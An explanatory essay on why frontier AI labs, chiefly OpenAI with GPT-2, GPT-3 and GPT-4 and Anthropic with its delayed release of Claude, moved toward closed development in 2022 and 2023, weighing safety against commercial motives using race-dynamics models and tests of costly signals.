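# How frontier AI labs turned to closed development in 2022 and 2023

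## What openness meant at AI labs before 2022

Closed development means building AI models without publishing the methods, data or finished models, or without releasing the models at all. It spread in 2022 and 2023 among frontier labs, companies whose models are at or near the most capable of their time. Two decisions mark the turn. Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not open it to the public until the following year. OpenAI launched GPT-4 as a product in March 2023 but disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

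Anthropic kept the public and rival labs from seeing what Claude could do, while OpenAI showed customers what its models could do but kept its methods secret. This difference is some evidence of whether safety or business drove the labs toward secrecy. A lab that fears setting off a race has a reason to hide what is possible, while a lab with a product to sell has to show what the product can do and benefits if nobody can copy it. But neither kind of secrecy establishes the motive by itself, because a secret method may also keep a dangerous model out of careless hands, and a company may hide a model simply because it is not finished.

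### What a lab can share or withhold

People speak of "open" and "closed" AI as if a lab had one switch to throw, a picture that *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) rejects as a false dichotomy. In practice a lab can decide separately about at least seven things:

- the existence of a model, which a lab can keep to itself even after training ends;
- its measured abilities, such as test scores and sample outputs;
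- the methods, including the design and size of the model, the training code and the settings of the training run;
- the training data;
- the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with suitable computers run and alter it;
- public access, through a website or an API (application programming interface), by which customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers;
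- safety findings, meaning known failures, test results and safeguards, which some developers publish in a document they call a system card.

A month before GPT-4 came out, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted most of these components into three groups: access to the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it. She wrote that labs may withhold the risk-analysis components because of concerns about intellectual property, consent or privacy, and the replication components because of concerns about competition, intellectual property or misuse. Secrecy about methods could therefore serve both commercial and safety aims, and specialists on release policy knew this before OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding details of GPT-4.

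Solaiman also drew up a scale of access with six levels. At the closed end, only the developer can use the system, and in the extreme case nobody outside a small group knows that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were fully closed, although their makers had announced them. The next levels are staged release, in which a developer releases a system in steps; hosted access through a website; API access; downloadable weights; and full openness, with data and code included. Claude in 2022 belongs at the closed end. GPT-4 fits the scale less well, because a lab can open up access while disclosing less about its methods. The public could use GPT-4, which puts it in the middle, but OpenAI released almost none of the material needed to replicate it.

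Weights are the hardest thing on the list to take back, because a developer can cut off an API customer but has no control over a file that someone has downloaded. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image model Stable Diffusion on hosted servers first and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, as Solaiman recounts.

### How developers train a language model, and what rivals want to know

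A large language model is a program that continues text. It is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The network receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software then checks which token actually came next. The lower the probability the network gave that token, the larger the error, which is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability. The software shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over billions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these all help it predict the next token.

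Developers call this stage pre-training. They then fine-tune GPT-4 and other chat models with human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic listed the main ingredients of better performance as training data, computation and improved algorithms. Several of the company's future founders had worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that larger models trained on more data improve in a predictable way. Predictability is what makes the numbers valuable to a competitor. Someone who learns a model's size, the amount of its data and its training compute (the total calculation used, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) learns roughly what it would cost to match. The three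 are also tied together. By a common rule of thumb,

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Anyone who knows two of them can estimate the third, so a lab that wants to keep one of these numbers secret has to keep a second one secret as well.

The choice of data matters for a different reason, which is that a rival can sometimes copy it after reading a single sentence. For GPT-2, its 2019 language model, OpenAI wanted web pages of decent quality without having to read them. It took pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, if the link had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for approval.

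### OpenAI from 2015 to 2020

In its founding announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company with no need to generate a financial return. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. Fortune (2015) observed the same day that commercially guided AI research was often published in papers too, so publishing alone did not set the new lab apart. The promise was also looser than its later reputation, since OpenAI encouraged publication but did not require it, and did not mention releasing trained models. Emails that became public years later show the founders discussing limits to openness within weeks of the launch.

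For a time OpenAI repeated the promise in its tax filings, where an American non-profit has to describe its mission. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects these descriptions by year. In 2016 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but it deleted that sentence in 2018.

OpenAI also published its Charter, a statement of principles, in 2018. Clark (2018), speaking for OpenAI, called it recent in testimony to the US House of Representatives on 18 April. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter describes competition as a danger, because a late race could leave no time for precautions, but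 does not give it as a reason to publish less. OpenAI added that reason five years later, for GPT-4. Two years before it had a product to sell, OpenAI was already predicting that it would publish less, which is some evidence that its safety concern was sincere. That evidence is limited, because the prediction was general enough to cover almost any later decision to hold something back.

OpenAI acted on the forecast on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but declined to release the full model. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam. The company published test scores, samples, a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training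 code. Outsiders could see what the model could do and read a good deal about how it worked. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

The company also knew that others could rebuild the model. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), it wanted a delay to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It released a model of 355 million parameters in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. Four research institutions worked with OpenAI on misuse, detection and bias under agreements that let the company block a partner's publication only on safety grounds. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune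 GPT-2 to write propaganda. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10; the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Researchers disagreed about the experiment from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, argued for release without claiming to settle the matter. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued against it because fake media had never been so easy to generate and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The quiet nine months do not show which was right. The delay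 may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring of public forums could also have missed skilled groups such as state agencies.

Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently rebuilt GPT-2 within those same months. The Munich student decided not to publish, while the Brown group published a similar model, partly to prove it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for a model OpenAI had already described. A lab that publishes its method and withholds only the weights can expect to delay replication by months. To delay it longer, the lab has to withhold the method too, or say nothing about the model.

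OpenAI had nothing on sale when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, though it announced a partnership with Microsoft later that year. Its commercial interest in GPT-3 was plain in 2020. It published a paper that gave the model's size, data sources and training compute, but it never released the weights. In June it began offering the model to selected customers through an API. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted this with the company's caution a year earlier. OpenAI (2020) said it had not open-sourced the model partly because sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, and partly because the models were too expensive for most outsiders to run. It also said that it could respond to misuse through an API, but could not adjust access to an open-source model that turned out to be harmful. In September OpenAI agreed to license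 GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

From this point on, safety and revenue are hard to separate in OpenAI's conduct. The API let the company both keep out spammers and charge customers, and either purpose would have been enough to justify building it. OpenAI put revenue first in its own list of reasons. The API also didn't completely hide how the models were built. Solaiman notes that outsiders worked out the parameter counts of GPT-3 models by using the API to run test software from EleutherAI, an open research collective.

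Other companies were closing their models as well. In Solaiman's charts of releases from 2018 to 2022, limits on access to language models become more common after GPT-2, and the number of closed systems across text, images and other media rises sharply after 2021. Models under six billion parameters tended to stay open, while larger ones, especially those from big companies, did not. Google and DeepMind were the most likely to close a system completely, while OpenAI usually allowed restricted access. BLOOM, a large model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open, was one exception to the trend. The charts don't cover every release, and they track who could use a model, which is weak evidence of how much its maker disclosed.

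### The founding of Anthropic

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. That project became Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. She had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees also joined the company, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round in May, raising $124 million in a round led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It said it would spend the money on making large models more reliable and easier to interpret and steer, and that it expected to focus on research for the immediate future.

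Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had signed the GPT-2 announcement. Members of Anthropic's team had also developed the scaling laws and led the effort to train GPT-3. By the time Anthropic had a strong model of its own in 2022, they had seen students reproduce GPT-2, which OpenAI had tried to hold back.

### Timeline, 2022 to 2023

The decisions at the two companies overlapped. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) dates ChatGPT's release to November. When ChatGPT brought language models to a mass audience, OpenAI and Anthropic each already had a newer model that the public could not use.

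| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude and keeps it for safety research |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Core views on AI safety* and discloses when it trained Claude |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | Anthropic launches Claude publicly |

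## What theory predicts about secrecy and AI races

The argument for keeping Claude private in 2022 and OpenAI's later warning about "acceleration risk" both depend on a theory of how AI developers respond to one another. The concern is race dynamics, in which each developer cuts safety work or moves faster for fear of losing to another. Secrecy might ease such a race or make it worse, and formal models give some idea of when to expect each outcome.

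### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later papers have extended. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

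Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, µ, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions gains a team at most one point, which rarely changes who wins if capabilities range up to 10 but often does if they range up to 1.

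In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

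s = µ / (en), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − µ / (en).

If µ is at least en, every team chooses full safety.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It chooses

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which each team knows only its own capability. Weaker teams take more risks to improve their chance of winning, while stronger teams take more precautions because they expect to win anyway. The probability of disaster is 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise. Here n is the number of teams, each team's capability is drawn uniformly from 0 to µ, and e is how bad a team considers a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

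If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to push its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that careful without tempting the runner-up to overtake. For µ of at least e, the probability of disaster is

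1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ),

and the last term drops out if µ is smaller than e.

With no information, two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) with µ = 1.5 each choose s = 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. With private information, the risk is 1 − (2 × 1.5)/(3 × 2), or 50%. With public information, it is 1 − 1.5/3 + 0.5³/(3 × 1.5²), or about 52%.

The last two averages are close, but the risk in individual races can differ widely. Suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its rival is only 0.2 behind and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.2. With private information, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7 and the risk is 30%.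 With public information, the leader sees that its rival is 1.2 behind, and the risk falls to zero.

Information about rivals therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. The added danger outweighs the added safety when capability matters a lot. With private information, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, a near tie at the top is enough, and the probability of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

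### When secrecy makes a race worse

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits the model with showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely. That summary is too broad, because the result changes with the numbers put into the formulas:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
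|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

When enmity falls by half, public information becomes slightly safer than private information. Having no information is always safest, but it means that teams don't know even their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. That describes 2022 poorly, because scaling laws by then let a lab predict roughly what a bigger model would achieve.

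The model also assumes that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this by adding luck. In their version, a team with score k₁ beats a team with score k₂ with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. In the case they plotted, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above 6. They expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers are still looking for an idea that works. Large language models in 2022 look more like the first case, which favours the argument for secrecy. However, the model has a single finish line,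 while AI companies release one product after another and a company that loses one round can win the next.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. The assumption that matters most for Claude is that the number of teams and their capabilities are fixed. In the model, information changes only how careful the teams are, but a company that sees a rival's impressive chatbot may also buy more chips, hire more people or enter the race for the first time. In the table, going from private to public information raises the risk between two bitter rivals from 50% to 52%, while adding three more teams raises it to 75%. These rough numbers suggest that avoiding new competitors is a stronger argument for hiding a surprising model than the separate argument about information.

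History offers examples of secrecy both restraining races and feeding them. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast Sputnik with South Africa's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, which led President Eisenhower to give priority to an American satellite programme he had neglected. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not prompt its rivals to do the same. But secrecy also fed the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but hid how many it had, and the United States built rapidly because it believed it was far behind. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it.

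*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) raises a newer objection. It models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is moderate, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace, because each knows that its rival will race if it does. Hiding models weakens that threat, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival sees its progress and reacts. If the delay before internal progress becomes visible passes a certain length, restraint collapses. The length of the delay doesn't matter when the danger is low, since the firms race regardless, or when it is high, since they can sustain restraint regardless.

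An unreleased Claude was this kind of hidden capability. But Fudenberg and Koh start from two firms that are already keeping pace with safety, so their result is about preserving a truce and applies less to a lab that wants to avoid provoking a race. The same lab might reasonably hide a model before a race begins and disclose its internal progress once rivals have agreed to slow down.

### Sharing methods in the short and long run

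These models are about what rivals know of each other's capability, whereas sharing methods raises the capability of everyone who can use them. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, analyzed the consequences of sharing over different periods.

In the short run he expected openness to do good, because many people can use the same code or algorithm at little extra cost, although the gain would be small because so much was already public. He was less sure about the medium run. If competitors can copy every idea, firms have less reason to pay for research. But openness also avoids duplicated work and helps a lab recruit, because researchers like to publish and build a reputation. He thought a single lab that chose to share more would probably speed up progress, but he could not say whether a general rule requiring openness would do the same.

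He worried about close competition in the long run, when AI might become far more capable than people. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leaders from the rest, so more groups can reach the frontier. A leader then loses the option of pausing. Making a finished system safe might take another six months, or the safe version might run a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead can accept either, but one with rivals just behind it may have to choose between safety and the lead.

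This is a safety argument for withholding a method even when the public can already see what the model does. It only works if the leader uses its lead to work on safety rather than to train the next model sooner. Researchers also disagree about whether a wide gap between the leader and its rivals is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a model in which a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, which supports keeping the gap wide. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Stafford and colleagues in which a wide gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile.

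Sharing can even slow a race if the leader gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The leader must have unpublished discoveries to offer and be willing to share them, or its rivals have no reason to hold back.

Bostrom's advice depended on what a lab would share and when. He thought developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals and governance. He thought openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify a race. Sharing code and scientific insights early might do little harm, because they would spread anyway, but it could become dangerous in the final stages of development. A lab could therefore start open and close later, much as OpenAI did. But he noted that openness a lab can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment"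 to share the benefits of advanced AI.

### When publication helps attackers

Besides the danger of a race, a lab may fear that criminals, propagandists or hostile states will use what it publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when a publication helps such attackers more than it helps defenders.

They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether those attackers can use it. Publication matters most to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A new scientific insight helps experts who nearly had it themselves, code helps the less skilled, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

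Whether disclosure helps defenders depends on whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on it and how easily it can spread. For software flaws, these factors usually favour disclosure, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fixes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Much of the debate over GPT-2 borrowed its reasoning from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the comparison is poor, because misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice.

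Software that detects machine-written text is only a partial answer. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that once a detector had filtered the model's articles, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They also rejected the common excuse for publishing that someone else will do it soon, and argued that a researcher should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow.

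Their framework covers deliberate misuse, but not races between developers or the wider benefits of science. Within that scope, it distinguishes between the items a lab might withhold. Weights can give a fraudster a capable model, whereas the parameter count and the amount of training compute are valuable to a rival company but of little use to a fraudster with no data centre. A lab that cites safety as its reason for withholding those numbers therefore has to rely on the race argument, because the misuse argument barely applies.

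### Outside scrutiny and concentrated power

Secrecy also has drawbacks for safety. Bostrom suspected that developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because tests soon expose a weak model, while an unsafe one may appear to work. Outsiders can correct that optimism, and some may care more about the public good than the developer does. If so, closing a project slows its safety work more than its other research. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets outsiders see what labs are working on, which they need to hold labs accountable.

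The other objection concerns power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to build AGI (AI with human-level general ability) and to decide its values. OpenAI began with a version of this argument. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of its founders, saying that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it harder for a small group to take control, but warned that a world with many competing AI powers might be unable to coordinate against shared dangers.

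CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who considers the near-term dangers of proprietary AI much greater than those of open-source misuse. It also quotes another critic, who accuses lobbyists for large companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to win licensing rules that would hold back open-source competitors. A company could profit from such rules even if it sincerely believed in the dangers. Bostrom observes that most groups will think of themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are.

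### Four tests of motive

A costly signal is an action that shows an intention because someone without that intention would find it too burdensome. Such a signal reveals more about a lab's motive than secrecy alone does.

Suppose that withholding a model costs a lab L in lost income and earns it b in reputation. A lab that cares about the danger also values reducing it at v. This lab will withhold the model if b + v is greater than L, while a lab that cares only about money will do so if b is greater than L. An observer can therefore tell the two apart by this decision only when L lies between b and b + v. If withholding the model loses little income, or if investors and recruits reward a reputation for caution, both labs will withhold it.

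A lab that gives up sales by keeping its work secret sends a costly signal that it cares about safety. Secrecy that protects a lab's sales doesn't send this signal, although the lab may still care about safety. Outsiders can easily overestimate the lost sales, because a company with no finished product and no sales team loses little by waiting. They can also overlook what a lab loses by keeping its methods secret, which may include researchers who leave for labs where they can publish.

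What a lab withholds can help show whether its motive is safety or competition. A lab motivated by safety would be selective, holding back what would help attackers or intensify a race while publishing its safety findings and known failures. If the motive were competitive, the lab would hold back whatever would help a rival copy its product, dangerous or not. Either motive could lead a lab to withhold training methods, which can be valuable and also speed up a race. A written risk assessment would help distinguish the motives, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

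**Do independent auditors receive it?** A lab can show details to outside examiners under a confidentiality agreement without giving them to rivals or criminals. OpenAI did this with four research institutions for GPT-2. A lab worried about safety should want such checks, despite some concern about leaks. A purely commercial lab has less to gain from them and may offer only what customers or regulators demand. Access to a finished model is weaker evidence of a safety motive than access to its training details, because every paying customer can use the model.

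If a lab keeps its secret after disclosure becomes more profitable, it probably has a reason other than profit, whereas dropping the policy as soon as that happens makes the competitive explanation more likely. However, the danger of disclosure may change at the same time. Once a rival has shown the public a similar capability, secrecy does less to prevent a race and costs more in lost sales, so a lab motivated by caution and one motivated by profit might both release their models at about the same time.

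| Test | What a safety motive predicts | What a competitive motive predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The lab accepts a real loss | Secrecy protects income or costs little |
| Type of item | The lab withholds dangerous items and shares safety findings | The lab withholds whatever helps rivals copy it |
| Auditors | Independent examiners see the withheld material | Examiners see little beyond what customers see |
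| Persistence | The policy follows the danger, even at a loss | The policy follows the profit |

A lab with mixed motives can produce the results in both columns. It might delay a model at real cost because it fears a race, and later hide its training methods because they are valuable. It might also have two reasons for a single decision, such as keeping a method from competitors while giving auditors full access to it. The tests can show that safety or profit influenced a decision, but finding one motive does not rule out the other.

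## Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, about three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Outsiders know about the decision only from later accounts, most of them from Anthropic's own people, and the reasons given in those accounts change over time.

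### Anthropic's explanations

Anthropic first explained the decision in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. It wrote that it had decided to prioritize using Claude "for safety research rather than public deployments". The statement appears in a passage on capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks in general. Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish this research because it doesn't want to speed up progress in capabilities, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it published nothing. It said it had now begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller.

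Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic warned that rapid progress could trigger races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems, but it did not connect that warning to Claude. It also wrote that it did not consider the systems then available an imminent danger. Its caution about showing Claude therefore makes most sense as a worry about how other developers would respond, rather than about the model itself doing great harm.

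Anthropic argued that it needed its own large models because some safety methods work only at scale, and because customers of another company's API cannot do the necessary experiments on a model's internals. This is a reason to build Claude but not to keep it from the public, because a company can study a model and sell it at the same time, as Anthropic has done since 2023. Research and sales conflict only if the company is short of staff or computing power.

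In 2024, TIME dated the decision to the summer of 2022, which fits a model trained that spring. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, has said that the company had a version for friends and family in the workplace chat program Slack but held back a wider release for fear of "too much acceleration". According to NDTV, Dario Amodei said on a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath in February 2026 that Anthropic had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, and estimated that the world had gained "a few months".

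Mann's "acceleration" is close to Anthropic's 2023 concern about speeding up progress, so the accounts do not contradict each other. But the 2023 text does not mention a large financial sacrifice or give an arms race as the reason for holding Claude back. Amodei described both after it was clear from ChatGPT how much a chatbot could earn and how rivals would react. By then he also had an interest in the story, because Anthropic was less than four months from filing to go public.

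One recollection suggests that the race motive predated ChatGPT. The writer Gwern Branwen has said that he discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. He came away believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, release only its second-best ones, and wait for another company to move first. However, Branwen wrote this account at least a year after the conversation.

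### What Anthropic published while it kept Claude private

Anthropic divided its research into three areas: capabilities; "alignment capabilities", or methods for training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", which examines whether such methods really work. It mostly withheld its capabilities research and published work from the other two areas. By March 2023 it had published studies of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output), bias, and abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow.

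Publishing alignment research while withholding capabilities research is roughly what a safety motive predicts. A competitive motive would also explain the withholding, so the publishing is better evidence of concern for safety. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment methods were often "economically valuable", and one it listed, training on human feedback, helped make chatbots pleasant enough to sell. A company that cared only about its lead would have had reason to keep such improvements to itself.

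The line between safety and capabilities research is blurred. Anthropic counted Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers using a written list of principles, as safety research. In the same document, it also gave the method as an example of AI starting to speed up AI research, because it reduces the need for human feedback. Publishing the method could therefore help rivals build better models faster, which Anthropic wanted to avoid by not publishing capabilities work.

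Anthropic withheld its methods for building Claude as well as the model itself, and it kept the methods private after Claude went on sale. In a footnote, it guessed that the leading models of 2023 had used about 50 times as much computation as the original GPT-3, but it gave no details behind its estimates.

### The delay as a costly signal

The most favourable outside reading of the decision came from CSET in October 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, asked how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable, and took the Claude delay as an example of a company doing so at its own expense. CSET distinguishes four kinds of costly signal:

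- tying hands, or making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break;
- sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, such as paying for test facilities;
- installment costs, which the sender pays in the future, such as submitting to continued verification;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can earn back, such as investing in models that are easier to interpret.

Imbrie and colleagues classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up potential future revenue that it could not recover. They argued that the company had shown it was willing to avoid the kind of "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur. In their view, Anthropic aimed to promote responsible norms across the industry and did not plan to recoup the lost revenue through a larger market share.

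"Decoding Intentions" was more critical of OpenAI. Researchers had welcomed the GPT-4 system card, but the paper judged that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it as a sign of commitment to safety. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a modest "research preview" built on GPT-3.5, which its customers already used widely. The public's response to ChatGPT alarmed the big technology companies, and Google set up a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. In the paper's view, the result was much like the race OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the paper, which makes favouritism towards Anthropic less likely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the passage.

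However, the delay could not have served as a signal to rivals, regulators or customers in 2022, because Anthropic did not tell the public about this sacrifice until March 2023, when the delay was ending. Secrecy was necessary if the aim was to avoid a race, but it also meant that the delay could influence industry norms only afterwards, and only among people who believed Anthropic's account of how good the model had been.

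Anthropic could probably also earn the money back, since a reputation for restraint attracts staff, investors and cautious corporate customers. In *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (Wall Street Journal, 2026), Hagey reported that Anthropic has an internal brand strategy of presenting itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. The company may have adopted that strategy long after 2022, and a sincere decision can still be good marketing. But under CSET's definitions, the delay looks at least partly like a reducible cost, which is weaker evidence of sincerity.

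### Other reasons to wait

Anthropic may also have kept Claude private in 2022 because it was not ready to sell it. When Claude launched in March 2023, a spokesperson said the company had spent several months investing in the infrastructure to serve the model and was now confident it could meet demand, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. This work probably began in late 2022, when Anthropic also ran a closed beta. So the company probably could not have served a mass audience in the summer of 2022. It may have been unable to launch, or it may have already decided not to and so had no reason to build the infrastructure.

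Events after ChatGPT's release give some support to the first possibility. By Amodei's account, the arms race had begun on 30 November and Anthropic was free to release its model, but it still took three and a half months to launch Claude, and then only with limited access. ForkLog reported that companies including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had used Claude for months before the launch, while app developers had to join a waiting list. The public got broad access only with Claude 2 in July 2023, and then only in the United States and Britain (CSET 2023). The delay after 30 November could have come from shortages of engineers, chips or finished safeguards, but not from fear of starting a race.

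Computing power would have been a constraint even with a finished product. Answering customers' questions ties up chips that a lab could use to train or study models. For a small research company, running a free public service might have meant doing less safety work. If so, keeping Claude for research and lacking the computing power to serve it to the public are two explanations of the same decision.

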